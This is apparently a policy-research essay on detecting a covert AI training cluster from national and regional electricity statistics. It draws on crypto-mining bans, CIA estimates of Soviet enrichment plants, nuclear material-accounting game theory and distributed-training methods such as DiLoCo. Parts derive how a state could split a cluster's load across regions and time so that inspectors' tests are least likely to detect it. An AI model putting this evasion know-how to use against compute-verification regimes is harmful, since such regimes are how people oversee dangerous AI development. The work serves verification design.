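Bitcoin mining in China is the largest case and the most discouraging for an inspector. Fortune cites a University of Cambridge estimate that China had 69.3% of the world's Bitcoin mining in early 2020. The whole network drew around 8,000 MW at the time, so China's share was about 5,500 MW, or 18 times the running example. The authorities ordered the mines to close in May and June 2021, and about half of the world's hashrate disappeared within weeks.

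China's annual electricity figures show no obvious trace of this. The country consumed about 8,300 TWh in 2021, of which the miners used 0.6%. With a 1% error, the smallest detectable load was 23,600 MW. National consumption grew by 10.3% that year.

Even provincial figures could miss the loss of mining load, though it should be easier to see there because mining was concentrated in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan. If Sichuan lost 2,000 MW of mining at midyear in 2021, the loss averaged over the year would be 1,000 MW, below the smallest load detectable at a 2% error, about 1,860 MW. Sichuan's total consumption still rose by about 14% that year, to roughly 327 TWh, one of the fastest increases in the country, because other customers added several times as much as the miners took away.

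Monthly data would give a fairer test, since 2,000 MW is more than 5% of Sichuan's average load. But miners used to move there each summer for cheap hydropower and leave in the autumn, so the baseline would have to account for a seasonal migration that nobody recorded precisely. Some bought power directly from small hydroelectric stations, which the grid companies' figures may have missed. Coal shortages also led many provinces to ration electricity from September. A careful month-by-month study of each province might still find the drop, but the annual totals do not show it, even to someone who knows when and where it happened.

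Some of the mining continued despite the ban. Cambridge's estimate of China's share of world mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then rose to about a fifth in September, which implies a forbidden load of more than 2,000 MW. Cambridge based this on the internet addresses of machines connecting to mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work, and published the evidence in May 2022, eight months after the rebound. These addresses can be misleading because miners can route their traffic through other countries. China's share was still 14% in late 2025, according to an industry index.

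### The CIA and the Urals power grid

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was hiding the electricity it used to enrich uranium for weapons. Its method at the time was gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The pumps use so much electricity that the power reaching a plant indicates how much enriched uranium it can produce. *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's declassified account from inside the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), describes how the agency estimated the power supplied to a plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals.

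The CIA tried two methods. Its economists estimated the region's generation and subtracted their estimate of its ordinary consumption, much as an inspector would with national statistics. Charles Reeves, who had once controlled power flows for Boston's electric company, traced the transmission lines to each site. Managers doubted that either method, or both together, would give reliable figures.

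An invented example shows the difficulty with subtraction. If the region generated 5,000 MW on average and ordinary customers used 4,000 MW, the remainder is 1,000 MW. With independent errors of 5% in each number, the uncertainty in the remainder is

√(250² + 200²) = 320 MW,

or about a third of the answer.

Reeves began with a photograph of the control room for the Urals grid, which he found in a Soviet magazine in August 1958. A diagram of the network covered one wall, but censors had taped over the names. He recognized one power station because a trade journal had published the arrangement of its lines. From that station he worked out other parts of the network, checking the number of generators at two other stations against what British visitors had counted in 1957. Photographs from balloons that had drifted over the region showed him the routes of some lines.

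One clue came from a book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals, which gave the length of a new high-voltage line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad from the line's starting point and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. He estimated that he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, along with reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 photographs taken on the ground.

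In April 1959 he estimated the electricity supply to the Verkh Neyvinsk plant at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, and the supply to the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30%. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk, and detailed study of the pictures showed that his estimate was about 10% too high, within his stated range. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so the flight could not check that estimate.

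Reeves measured a site that the CIA already suspected, nearly eight years after the 102-mile line went into service. He did not discover it from a surplus in the region's electricity use. Nor could he tell from a site's power use what the site was for. He assigned up to 100 MW to an unidentified complex farther north, and only the U-2 pictures showed that nuclear weapons were made and stored there.

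Converting megawatts into uranium added another uncertainty, because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls that specialists needed months to interpret a single aerial picture. An inspector converting a cluster's power into computing would face a similar problem if the chips were unfamiliar.

The plant was also much larger relative to its grid than an AI cluster would be in a big country today. A 1961 CIA report put generating capacity in the Urals at about 6,500 MW, so Verkh Neyvinsk's load was equivalent to 14% of the region's capacity. The plant used about 3% of all Soviet electricity. A load using the same share of China's electricity in 2025 would draw about 35,000 MW, nearly 120 times as much as the running example.

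### Cases that nobody noticed

The table compares the hidden loads with their grids. Shares are of average demand unless the table states otherwise.

| Case | Load | Share of the grid | What revealed it | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2021 | 500–860 MW | 4–7% | National total and shortages | About 4 months |
| Iran, since 2019 | 930–2,000 MW | 1.3–2.9% of peak | National total, then local searches | Unknown |
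| Malaysia, 2020–2025 | About 200 MW | 1.4% | Local meters and inspections | Varied by building |
| China, after the ban | Over 2,000 MW | 0.2% | Internet addresses | About 8 months |
| Verkh Neyvinsk, 1950s | About 900 MW | 14% of regional capacity | Power lines, for a site already suspected | Nearly 8 years to estimate its size |

In these cases, no load smaller than 1% of its grid was first noticed from an electricity total, and the running example is far below 1% of the grid in China, India or the United States.

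The miners were also easier to find than a covert cluster would be, because no state was protecting them. Governments wanted to catch them, and utilities could read the meters and enter the buildings. Researchers could also check the electricity figures against Bitcoin's public hashrate, but a secret training run would have no equivalent public figure. However, a 300 MW cluster at one site is a far more conspicuous customer than thousands of small premises.

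A more basic problem is that the table can include only loads that someone noticed. Five successes might mean that only five such loads existed, or that 50 existed and 45 are still unknown. The table therefore shows that detection is possible, but not how likely it is.

Loads known for other reasons give a less biased test. Russia restricted cryptocurrency mining in three regions of eastern Siberia from January 2025, and www1.ru's *Energy Restrictions* (2025) reports that their load fell by 320 MW. ForkLog reports a further drop of about 50 MW in the North Caucasus. The three Siberian regions use roughly 80 TWh a year, for which the smallest detectable load at a 1% error is 230 MW. Fyodor Opadchy, who heads the national grid operator, said the operator saw the effect directly on its instruments because the mines there were large customers.

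The effect was harder to see in Moscow, where a ban on cryptocurrency mining took effect in the city and the surrounding region on August 15, 2026. Two months later, Opadchy could not yet tell what the ban had done, even though he knew its date and had access to the operator's own data. The amounts were "not very large", he explained in ПРАЙМ's *В "Системном операторе" оценили эффект от запрета майнинга криптовалют* (2026), and the Moscow system is more than a tenth of the whole country's. Industry statistics also arrive late, and mining has no category of its own. The Moscow system uses about 120 TWh a year, so the smallest detectable load would be 340 MW.

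In the United States, cryptocurrency mining was legal and the grid published hourly figures, but the statistics agency, EIA, could estimate only that miners probably used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, or about 2,700 to 10,500 MW (*Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations*, 2024). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, notes that the estimate relied on Cambridge's worldwide data and public information about 52 sites, and that a lawsuit blocked an attempt to collect better figures. Members of Congress had more success when they asked companies directly, and seven reported using a total of 1,045 MW, according to the Office of Senator Merkley's *Dems cite ‘disturbing’ data on crypto, demand new rules*.

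Norway has a much smaller grid and still has trouble measuring how much electricity its cryptocurrency miners use. Its communications regulator began a new attempt in 2026 but was unsure how reliable the result would be. *Nkom skal finne ut hvor mye strøm som brukes på kryptovaluta* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that all earlier estimates of the country's data center consumption were far off.

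## Does splitting the load across regions make it harder to detect?

The illegal miners in Malaysia were scattered over more than 13,000 premises. A state could also divide a covert cluster, though over far fewer sites. If it split a 300 MW cluster into ten 30 MW sites, each in a different region, demand would rise by 30 MW in each region, but the national total would still rise by 300 MW. The inspector therefore has to decide whether to test regional demand, national demand or both.

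Nuclear inspectors have faced the same choice for decades. A large reprocessing plant recovers about 10 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel, and a measurement error of 1% could hide enough for several weapons. To check for theft, inspectors take the plutonium present at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains. If none was stolen, this material balance should be zero apart from measurement error, just as a region's residual should be zero apart from noise if the region has no hidden load.

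Inspectors could draw up one material balance a year for the whole plant or many smaller ones, by week or by part of the plant. *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) shows that smaller balances, despite their smaller errors, do not help catch a thief who spreads the losses in the least detectable way. *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) gives a full proof for divisions in time, and Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that the result also holds for divisions in space.

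All of this work concerns nuclear material, and none of these sources applies it to regional electricity demand. A material balance should be zero because matter does not disappear, whereas an electricity baseline is only a prediction. The result applies to electricity demand to the extent that errors in regional baselines behave like measurement errors.

### Setting up the contest

The calculation needs a few symbols.

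| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of regions |
| x | Column of n residuals, one for each region |
| m | Column of n hidden loads, one for each region, none of them negative |
| L | Total hidden load, the sum of the entries in m |
| Σ | Covariance matrix of the residuals, with n rows and n columns |
| e | Column of n ones |
| z | Alarm threshold in standard deviations, 1.645 for 5% false alarms |
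| Φ | Share of a standard bell curve below a given value, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84% |

The diagonal of Σ holds each region's variance, which is its noise squared. Every other entry is the covariance of two regions, which is their correlation times the noise of each. A prime turns a column into a row, so e'x is the sum of the regional residuals, which is the national residual, and e'm is L. The sum of all the entries in Σ is e'Σe, which is the variance of the national residual.

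For example, if two regions have independent noise of 100 MW and 200 MW, their variances are 10,000 and 40,000. Then e'Σe is 50,000, and the national noise is √50,000, or 224 MW.

The state chooses m, the division of the load. The inspector chooses a test with a false-alarm probability of 5%. The state wants to minimize the detection probability and the inspector wants to maximize it, and neither knows the other's choice.

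### Why the national total gives the best guarantee

Suppose first that the inspector somehow knows the division. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, then identifies the best test: compare how likely the data would be with the load and without it. If the errors follow a bell curve, this comparison reduces to a weighted sum of the residuals,

m'Σ⁻¹x,

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. When the regions are independent, each region's weight is its hidden load divided by its variance, so the regions with the most load and the least noise count most. The detection probability is

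Φ(√(m'Σ⁻¹m) − z).

The state's best reply is to choose the division that makes m'Σ⁻¹m as small as possible while the total stays at L. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets a limit on how small it can be:

L² = (e'm)² ≤ (e'Σe)(m'Σ⁻¹m).

Dividing both sides by e'Σe shows that m'Σ⁻¹m can't be less than L²/(e'Σe). It reaches that minimum only when the division is

m* = LΣe/(e'Σe).

Each entry of Σe is the covariance between one region's residual and the national residual. The load is therefore hardest to detect when each region's share of it equals that region's share of the national variance. In the two-region example, a 300 MW load splits into 60 MW and 240 MW. The noisier region has twice the noise but receives four times the load, because variance is noise squared.

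Now put m* into the inspector's best test. The Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel, every region receives the same weight, and the weighted sum becomes a multiple of e'x, the national residual. So against the least detectable division, the best test ignores the regional detail and looks only at the total. Its detection probability is

Φ(L/√(e'Σe) − z).

| Division of 300 MW (quieter region, noisier region) | Best test if the inspector knows the division | Test on the national total |
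|---|---|---|
| 300 MW, 0 MW | 91% | 38% |
| 150 MW, 150 MW | 51% | 38% |
| 0 MW, 300 MW | 44% | 38% |
| 60 MW, 240 MW | 38% | 38% |

Splitting the load across regions can lower the chance of detection to that of the national test, 38%, but no further. An inspector who tests the national total has a 38% chance of detecting the load however the state divides it. If the state divides the load 60–240, no test gives the inspector a better chance than 38%. Neither side can therefore do better unless the other makes a mistake, a situation mathematicians call a saddle point.

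This also holds if the state picks a division at random, since the national test works equally well against every division. The result can fail if some region's residual tends to fall when the national residual rises. The formula would then give that region a negative load, which is impossible, and the inspector could do better than the national test. Such regions are probably rare, because each region's residual is part of the national one.

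The national total also cancels errors in the electricity recorded as flowing between provinces. The 1% error in Inner Mongolia's net exports considered earlier would shift its calculated demand by about 350 MW, but it would shift the demand of the provinces that receive the power by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the national total would not change. Inventory errors in a nuclear plant cancel in the same way, because the inventory at the end of one period is also the inventory at the start of the next. If inspectors overstate it, one balance comes out too low and the next too high, but the error disappears when they add the two.

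### An example with ten regions

If a country has ten regions, each with independent noise of 100 MW, the national noise is √(10 × 100²), or 316 MW. If 100 MW were 2% of each region's demand, the country would use about 440 TWh a year, roughly as much as France.

The load of a 300 MW cluster in a single region is three times that region's noise. An inspector who knows which region to test will detect the cluster with probability Φ(3 − 1.645), or 91%.

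Usually the inspector does not know which region contains the cluster and has to test all ten. Ten tests with a 5% false-alarm probability each would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time. To keep the probability of any false alarm at 5%, the inspector has to limit each test to 0.5%, which raises the threshold from 165 MW to 258 MW. The chance of an alarm in the right region then falls to 66%.

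The table shows what happens as the state divides the load equally among more regions.

| Regions with a site | Load at each site | Best test if the inspector knows the regions | Ten separate tests | Test on the national total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 MW | 91% | 66% | 24% |
| 2 | 150 MW | 68% | 26% | 24% |
| 3 | 100 MW | 53% | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 60 MW | 38% | 11% | 24% |
| 10 | 30 MW | 24% | 11% | 24% |

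The fourth column gives the chance of an alarm in at least one region that has a site. The first split causes most of the drop, lowering the chance from 66% to 26%. With three or more sites, separate regional tests are less likely to detect the load than a test of the national total, because no single residual is large enough to cross the higher threshold. A pooled test, which combines the residuals of all regions, still counts the full 300 MW.

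Separate tests are much better when the whole load is in one place. Sandia National Laboratories notes that the Avenhaus–Jaech result covers "protracted" losses, which a thief spreads over several balances, but not "abrupt" losses, which fall in a single balance. A cluster at one site in an unknown region is the equivalent of an abrupt loss. Avenhaus shows that the best test for abrupt losses does not reduce to a simple sum, and he could not calculate the thief's best strategy. Ten separate tests are a practical substitute for the best test.

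The inspector can also run both kinds of test. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) found no single test that was best for every pattern of loss. It recommends pairing a test for steady losses with one for occasional losses and dividing the permitted false alarms between them. In the ten-region example, the inspector could allow a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for the national test and 0.25% for each regional test. This would give at least a 58% chance of detecting a single site and at least a 16% chance of detecting an evenly spread cluster. Each figure is eight percentage points lower than with the test suited to that case, but the inspector doesn't have to guess whether the state has split its load.

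### What happens when regional errors move together

If every pair of regions in the example has a correlation of 0.3, their errors cancel less and the national variance is

10 × 100² + 90 × 0.3 × 100² = 370,000,

which makes the national noise 608 MW. The chance of detecting an evenly spread 300 MW load falls from 24% to 12%.

A load in one region becomes easier to detect, however, because the inspector can use the other nine regions to estimate the shared error. If they are all above their baselines, the weather model has probably underestimated demand everywhere, and the inspector can subtract the estimated error from the tenth region's residual. This reduces the noise in that region from 100 MW to 87 MW. The best test then detects a 300 MW load in a known region 96% of the time. If the region is unknown, testing all ten and correcting for multiple comparisons detects the load about 81%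 of the time.

| Correlation between regions | One site, ten separate tests | Evenly spread, national test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 12% |

Splitting the load helps the state more when errors are correlated across regions. An inspector can remove a shared error by comparing regions, but an evenly spread load raises demand in every region by the same amount, so it looks just like a shared error.

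The Australian forecasts described earlier give a rough idea of how correlated regional errors are. If errors in the five regions had been independent, their typical sizes in AEMO's record, weighted by each region's approximate share of consumption, would imply an error of about 1.3% for the whole market. The actual error was also 1.3%, so the average correlation was close to zero. But this uses the updated forecast for 2021–22. With the original forecast, which used data that AEMO later revised, the whole-market error was 2.6%, and the implied correlation is about 0.5. Five years of data is too little to determine the correlation, and a single data mistake shared across regions can change the estimate substantially.

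### When splitting helps

How much a state gains by splitting the load depends on how large the total load is compared with regional and national noise. The next table uses the same ten independent regions and varies the size of the cluster.

| Hidden load | One site, ten separate tests | Evenly spread, national test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 2% | 7% |
| 100 MW | 6% | 9% |
| 200 MW | 28% | 16% |
| 300 MW | 66% | 24% |
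| 500 MW | 99% | 47% |
| 800 MW | Over 99.9% | 81% |
| 1,200 MW | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A cluster that draws less than the regional noise of 100 MW doesn't need to be split to avoid detection. Even if the whole cluster is in one region, neither test's detection rate is much higher than its false alarm rate.

Splitting a cluster across regions affects detection most when its total load is between roughly 200 MW and 800 MW. A 500 MW cluster in one region would almost certainly trigger an alarm, but the same cluster spread evenly over ten regions would escape detection about half the time. These figures don't account for the training efficiency a cluster loses when it is divided.

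Splitting a load across regions does not hide it if the total is well above the national noise of 316 MW. A 1,200 MW load, for example, is nearly four times that noise, so the national test detects it however it is divided.

The running example falls in a different range in different countries. The noise figures below follow from the error percentages assumed earlier.

| Country | Noise in one region | National noise | Where 300 MW falls |
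|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,050 MW (Guangdong) | 11,800 MW | Below the noise of a large province |
| United States | 1,140 MW (Texas) | 4,800 MW | Below the noise of a large state |
| France | About 85 MW | 510 MW | Between regional and national noise |
| Kazakhstan | – | 210 MW | Slightly above national noise |
| Ireland | – | 56 MW | Far above national noise |

In China and the United States, regional statistics would help an inspector only in the smaller provinces and states. Suppose the inspector tests each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions separately and keeps the overall false-alarm probability at 5%. A new 300 MW load would trigger an alarm more than 99% of the time in Tibet but only 12% of the time in Hainan, where demand is about three times Tibet's. These figures use the 3% error assumed earlier for both. If Hainan's error were 2%, its detection rate would rise to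 38%. The test would be practically useless in Guangdong.

France is the clearest case in which splitting could matter. The table's regional figure assumes twelve mainland regions of equal size, each with a 2% error. Twelve separate tests would detect a 300 MW cluster in one region about 81% of the time. If the state spread the load evenly, the inspector's best option would be the national test, which would detect the cluster about one time in seven. The national test would detect a 900 MW cluster 55% of the time.

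In Kazakhstan, splitting the load could lower the chance of detection only to about 41%, which is the national test's chance of detecting it at a 1.5% error. At a 1% error, the minimum would be 68%. In Ireland, splitting the load would not help hide it, because the national total alone would reveal a 300 MW load more than 99.9% of the time.

Regional data can help the inspector decide where to look after a national alarm, even when they don't raise the chance of detection. The inspector can rank the regions by residual and start with the largest, though if the load is spread evenly, the ranking would mostly reflect noise.

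### Adding up evidence over time

The same theorem applies to splitting the load across months or years. If a state needs a fixed amount of energy for a training run and can use it at any time during a year, the inspector gets the highest guaranteed probability of detection by testing the year's total. Dividing the year into months does not raise that probability. Sandia National Laboratories gives a similar example for nuclear material. If inspectors want to detect a loss within three months, a single three-month balance gives the highest guaranteed probability of detection, and monthly balances do not improve it.

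The longer a cluster runs, the easier it is to detect, because its energy use adds up over the years. If yearly errors are independent, the ratio of load to noise grows with the square root of the number of years. In the ten-region example, an evenly spread 300 MW load would reach an 80% detection probability after about 7 years, or about 25 years if the correlation between regions' errors were 0.3.

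Persistent errors can slow or stop this improvement. Avenhaus and colleagues calculated the effect for a model reprocessing plant with 60 balances, each covering five working days. One balance had an error of 4 kg of plutonium. If technicians recalibrated the instruments after every balance, the error over all 60 would be about 21 kg. If they never recalibrated, the same bias would enter every balance, and the total error would be 154 kg.

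With these persistent errors, a thief who took 50 kg in nearly equal amounts over all 60 balances would face at most a 9% chance of detection. If the thief took the same 50 kg over just twelve of the balances, in two blocks of six, the best test would detect it more than 99% of the time. Inspectors can estimate the bias from the balances without a loss and subtract it from the others, but a nearly equal loss in every balance looks like more bias.

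The chance of detecting the two blocks of six also depended heavily on the test. A test on the running total of all balances so far had a 9% chance, while a test that first removed the correlations between balances had a chance of more than 99%. The running-total test did better against steady losses, with a 90% chance of detection when the thief took 500 kg evenly, compared with 26% for the other test.

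An electricity baseline can also have a persistent bias. If a cluster has been running since the record began, its electricity use could be mistaken for that bias, just as a small theft repeated in every balance could be.

### How long should an inspector wait?

A longer record strengthens the test but delays the result. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, a later Karlsruhe study, uses separate games for cases where the timing of detection matters and cases where it doesn't. In the static game, all that matters is whether detection occurs. In the sequential game, the inspector can act after each new result and gains more from acting early.

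Cumulative-sum tests are a compromise. Instead of waiting until the end of the year, the inspector updates a score each month:

new score = old score + residual − k.

The score resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit, h. The allowance, k, is usually half the load that the inspector wants to detect, so the score tends to fall during ordinary fluctuations and rise when a hidden load of that size is present.

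In an invented example, a country has monthly noise of 300 MW, about 2% of Kazakhstan's demand. An inspector looking for a 300 MW load sets k at 150 MW and h at 1,200 MW. A cluster starts in month 4 of the record.

| Month | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 MW | 50 |
| 2 | −350 MW | 0 |
| 3 | 250 MW | 100 |
| 4 | 500 MW | 450 |
| 5 | 100 MW | 400 |
| 6 | 600 MW | 850 |
| 7 | 450 MW | 1,150 |
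| 8 | −50 MW | 950 |
| 9 | 700 MW | 1,500 (alarm) |

No single month is conclusive, but the score crosses the limit in the cluster's sixth month. If errors are independent from month to month, these settings would, on average, produce a false alarm about once every 28 years and detect a 300 MW load after about eight months. If errors persisted from month to month, false alarms would be much more frequent, and the inspector would have to raise the limit and wait longer.

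The reset to zero helps detect a load that starts late. A plain running total includes all earlier years, so a few years of demand below the baseline could mask a new cluster for a long time. Once the score returns to zero, those years no longer affect it.

Even at eight months, the alarm would usually come after the run had finished, because a run at the most permissive cap would take only about 80 days. It could still reveal a cluster that the state kept running for further work.

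*Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) proposes examining data daily or every ten days but deciding only once a year whether to raise an alarm. This preserves the detail needed to catch abrupt losses and limits the yearly false-alarm rate, but it does not make the decision any earlier. Avenhaus quotes a 1981 statement that the International Atomic Energy Agency never gave timeliness the same importance as the ability to detect a loss. An agreement on AI training might need to give timeliness more weight, because a few months can be enough to complete the forbidden training.

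### How much depends on the assumptions?

The guarantee assumes that the data are reported honestly. Avenhaus and colleagues call this "a very important point" in their study, and it is at least as important when the suspected state compiles the statistics.

It also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Burr and colleagues justify this for nuclear balances because each one combines many separate measurements, and sums of many small errors tend toward that shape. National electricity demand also combines many small errors, but a pandemic, a smelter failure or a data revision can cause a single large one, so large errors occur more often than a bell curve predicts.

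Suppose the residuals in each of the ten regions have the same standard deviation but heavier tails than a bell curve (Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom). If the inspector keeps the old thresholds, the ten separate tests will raise a false alarm about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Raising each region's threshold from 258 MW to 326 MW would restore the 5% rate, but the chance of finding a 300 MW cluster in one region would then be 37%, compared with 66% under the bell curve. The national test would hardly change, because its threshold is fewer standard deviations above the mean and the sum of ten independent residuals is closer to a bell curve.

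The last assumption is that the inspector knows Σ. For ten regions, it contains ten variances and 45 covariances. Ten years of annual data are too few to estimate them all, and the estimated matrix would not have an inverse. The inspector would have to use monthly data or assume a simple pattern, such as the same correlation between every pair of regions. The national test needs only one number, the variance of the total.

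That variance and the average level of demand are both uncertain. If the inspector estimates them from ten earlier years and raises the thresholds to compensate, the national test's chance of detecting 300 MW falls from 24% to about 21%. The chance that ten separate regional tests detect the same load at a single site falls from 66% to about 41%. This drop is larger because the regional thresholds lie further out in the tail, where a small error in the estimated noise matters more. With a short record, the inspector therefore loses much of the advantage that regional tests have against a cluster at one site.

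## How much training efficiency does splitting cost?

The detection figures for a divided cluster are based on the assumption that ten 30 MW sites can do the same work as one 300 MW site. This assumption favors the state, because chips that share a training run have to exchange data constantly, and distance slows the exchange. If splitting the cluster makes training less efficient, the state needs more power or more time to get the same result.

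### Why chips have to communicate

An AI model has billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the model learns from huge amounts of text. The chips take a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicts it, and calculate how each parameter should change. This list of changes is called the gradient. The chips use it to update the parameters, then go on to the next batch.

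To speed up training, developers split the chips into many groups, give each group a copy of the model, and divide every batch among them. Each group processes different text, so it calculates a different gradient. In synchronous training, the groups average their gradients at every step before updating their copies, which keeps the copies identical. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy for tens or hundreds of steps before combining it with the others.

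Chips within a group exchange data even more often, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousand times less than the links between servers. A divided cluster would therefore normally keep each copy of the model inside one site and send only gradients or parameters between sites.

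Synchronous training also runs only as fast as its slowest chip, and one failure can stop the whole run. Meta's Llama 3 405B training run, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

### A synchronous run across 23 sites

With a fast enough network, synchronous training can work over long distances. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 2025 design for a 10 GW training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near a gas plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber connects the sites in a ring.

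The design assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they add little to learning. Epoch AI estimates that limit at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives

2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion = 1.8 million steps.

For training to finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI rounds this to 5 seconds and allows 5% of it, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange between sites.

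Part of that time is latency, the delay before a signal arrives. Light in fiber needs about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so

4,800 km × 5 microseconds = 24 milliseconds.

The rest depends on bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1,150 trillion bits. A link of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second sends it in 192 milliseconds, which brings the total to about 220 milliseconds, within the limit.

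The 5% is a worst case because it assumes the chips do nothing else during the exchange, when in practice some of the exchange can overlap with computation. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the servers would cost another $150 billion. Epoch AI does not estimate the cost of the extra points of failure or the more complicated engineering.

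The smallest site in this design has 300 MW, as much as the whole cluster in the running example. A smaller cluster would need a much smaller network. A run at the most permissive proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, would use a fiftieth of the computing in Epoch AI's example. If the model and its data each shrank about sevenfold and the run took 80 days, each step would last about 10 seconds, because the largest useful batch shrinks more slowly than the data. Keeping the exchange under 5% of each step would require about 340 terabits per second, or seven pairs of fibers instead of the 120 in Epoch AI's design.

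This weakens one argument for the inspector. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests that even if each site were small enough to hide, the sites would need huge amounts of new fiber, and its construction would be easy to track. This argument is more convincing for a 10 GW network than for a 300 MW one.

Real tests have come close to Epoch AI's 5%. Nvidia reports 96% scaling efficiency for training across several data centers, which means about 4% more computing for the same result. Epoch AI also mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

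China Telecom trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips linked by 120 km of installed fiber and reached over 95% of single-site performance, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom achieves 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. The company has since announced a similar run over 500 km (Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*). At 1.6 kW per chip, though, 1,024 chips draw less than 2 MW.

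### China's 98% figure

Gizmodo (2025) reports a higher figure for China's Future Network Test Facility, an optical network of about 55,000 km that links computing centers in 40 cities. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, told the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* that the linked centers achieve 98% of a single center's efficiency.

This figure is weak evidence because it comes from the head of the project, and "efficiency" could refer to a training run or only to the network. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes a different test, in which the network moved 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours, which works out to 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). At that speed, sending one gradient for a 175-billion-parameter model would take 28 seconds, far too long for an exchange at every step. But the facility may have much more capacity than this transfer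 used.

China's interest in the technique is easier to establish. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, describes combining several computing centers to train one model. It lists energy supply among the difficulties of putting tens of thousands of chips or more in a single cluster. A state could therefore develop these methods for ordinary reasons and later use them to divide a covert cluster.

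### DiLoCo's inner and outer steps

The best-known form of low-communication training is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site has its own copy of the model, known as a replica, and its own share of the data. A round of training has two parts:

1. Each site trains its replica as usual for a set number of inner steps, often 30 to 500, without contacting the others.
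2. The sites measure how far each parameter has moved since the round began and average those movements. They then apply the average to the last shared version of the model. This is the outer step, and every site starts the next round from the result.

Suppose two sites start with a parameter at 1.00. After 30 inner steps, it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other, so it has fallen by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08. If the outer step applies 80% of the average, the new shared value is

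1.00 − 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.936.

The outer step usually also includes momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If a parameter keeps moving in the same direction, its outer steps become larger.

Exchanging data every 30 steps instead of every step reduces total traffic about thirtyfold. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time. For a 405-billion-parameter model, synchronous training needed 324 Gbps, and DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps needed 34 Gbps.

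The replicas drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can produce a worse model than training a single model on all the data. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, a 2026 paper, says that the "communication savings come at the cost of aggregation quality".

### What the loss gap costs in computing

Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of up to 10 billion parameters. They measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo's loss with two replicas was 0.1% lower than ordinary training's. It was 0.3% higher with four replicas and 1.1% higher with eight.

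These gaps sound tiny, but reducing loss takes a lot of computing. In the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They used 20 tokens of data per parameter, so doubling the model also doubles the data and quadruples the computing. Loss therefore falls with computing to the power of 0.0477, half the exponent for N. To make up for a loss that is a fraction g too high, a developer has to multiply the computing by

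(1 + g)^(1 ÷ 0.0477) = (1 + g)^21.

A gap of 1% thus takes about 23% more computing to close. The table applies this to the 2.4-billion-parameter models, using the unrounded losses.

| Training method | Loss | Extra computing against ordinary training | Extra computing against DiLoCo with one replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.326 | – | – |
| DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2.317 | −8% | – |
| DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 2.323 | −3% | 6% |
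| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | 2.332 | 6% | 15% |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 2.351 | 25% | 36% |

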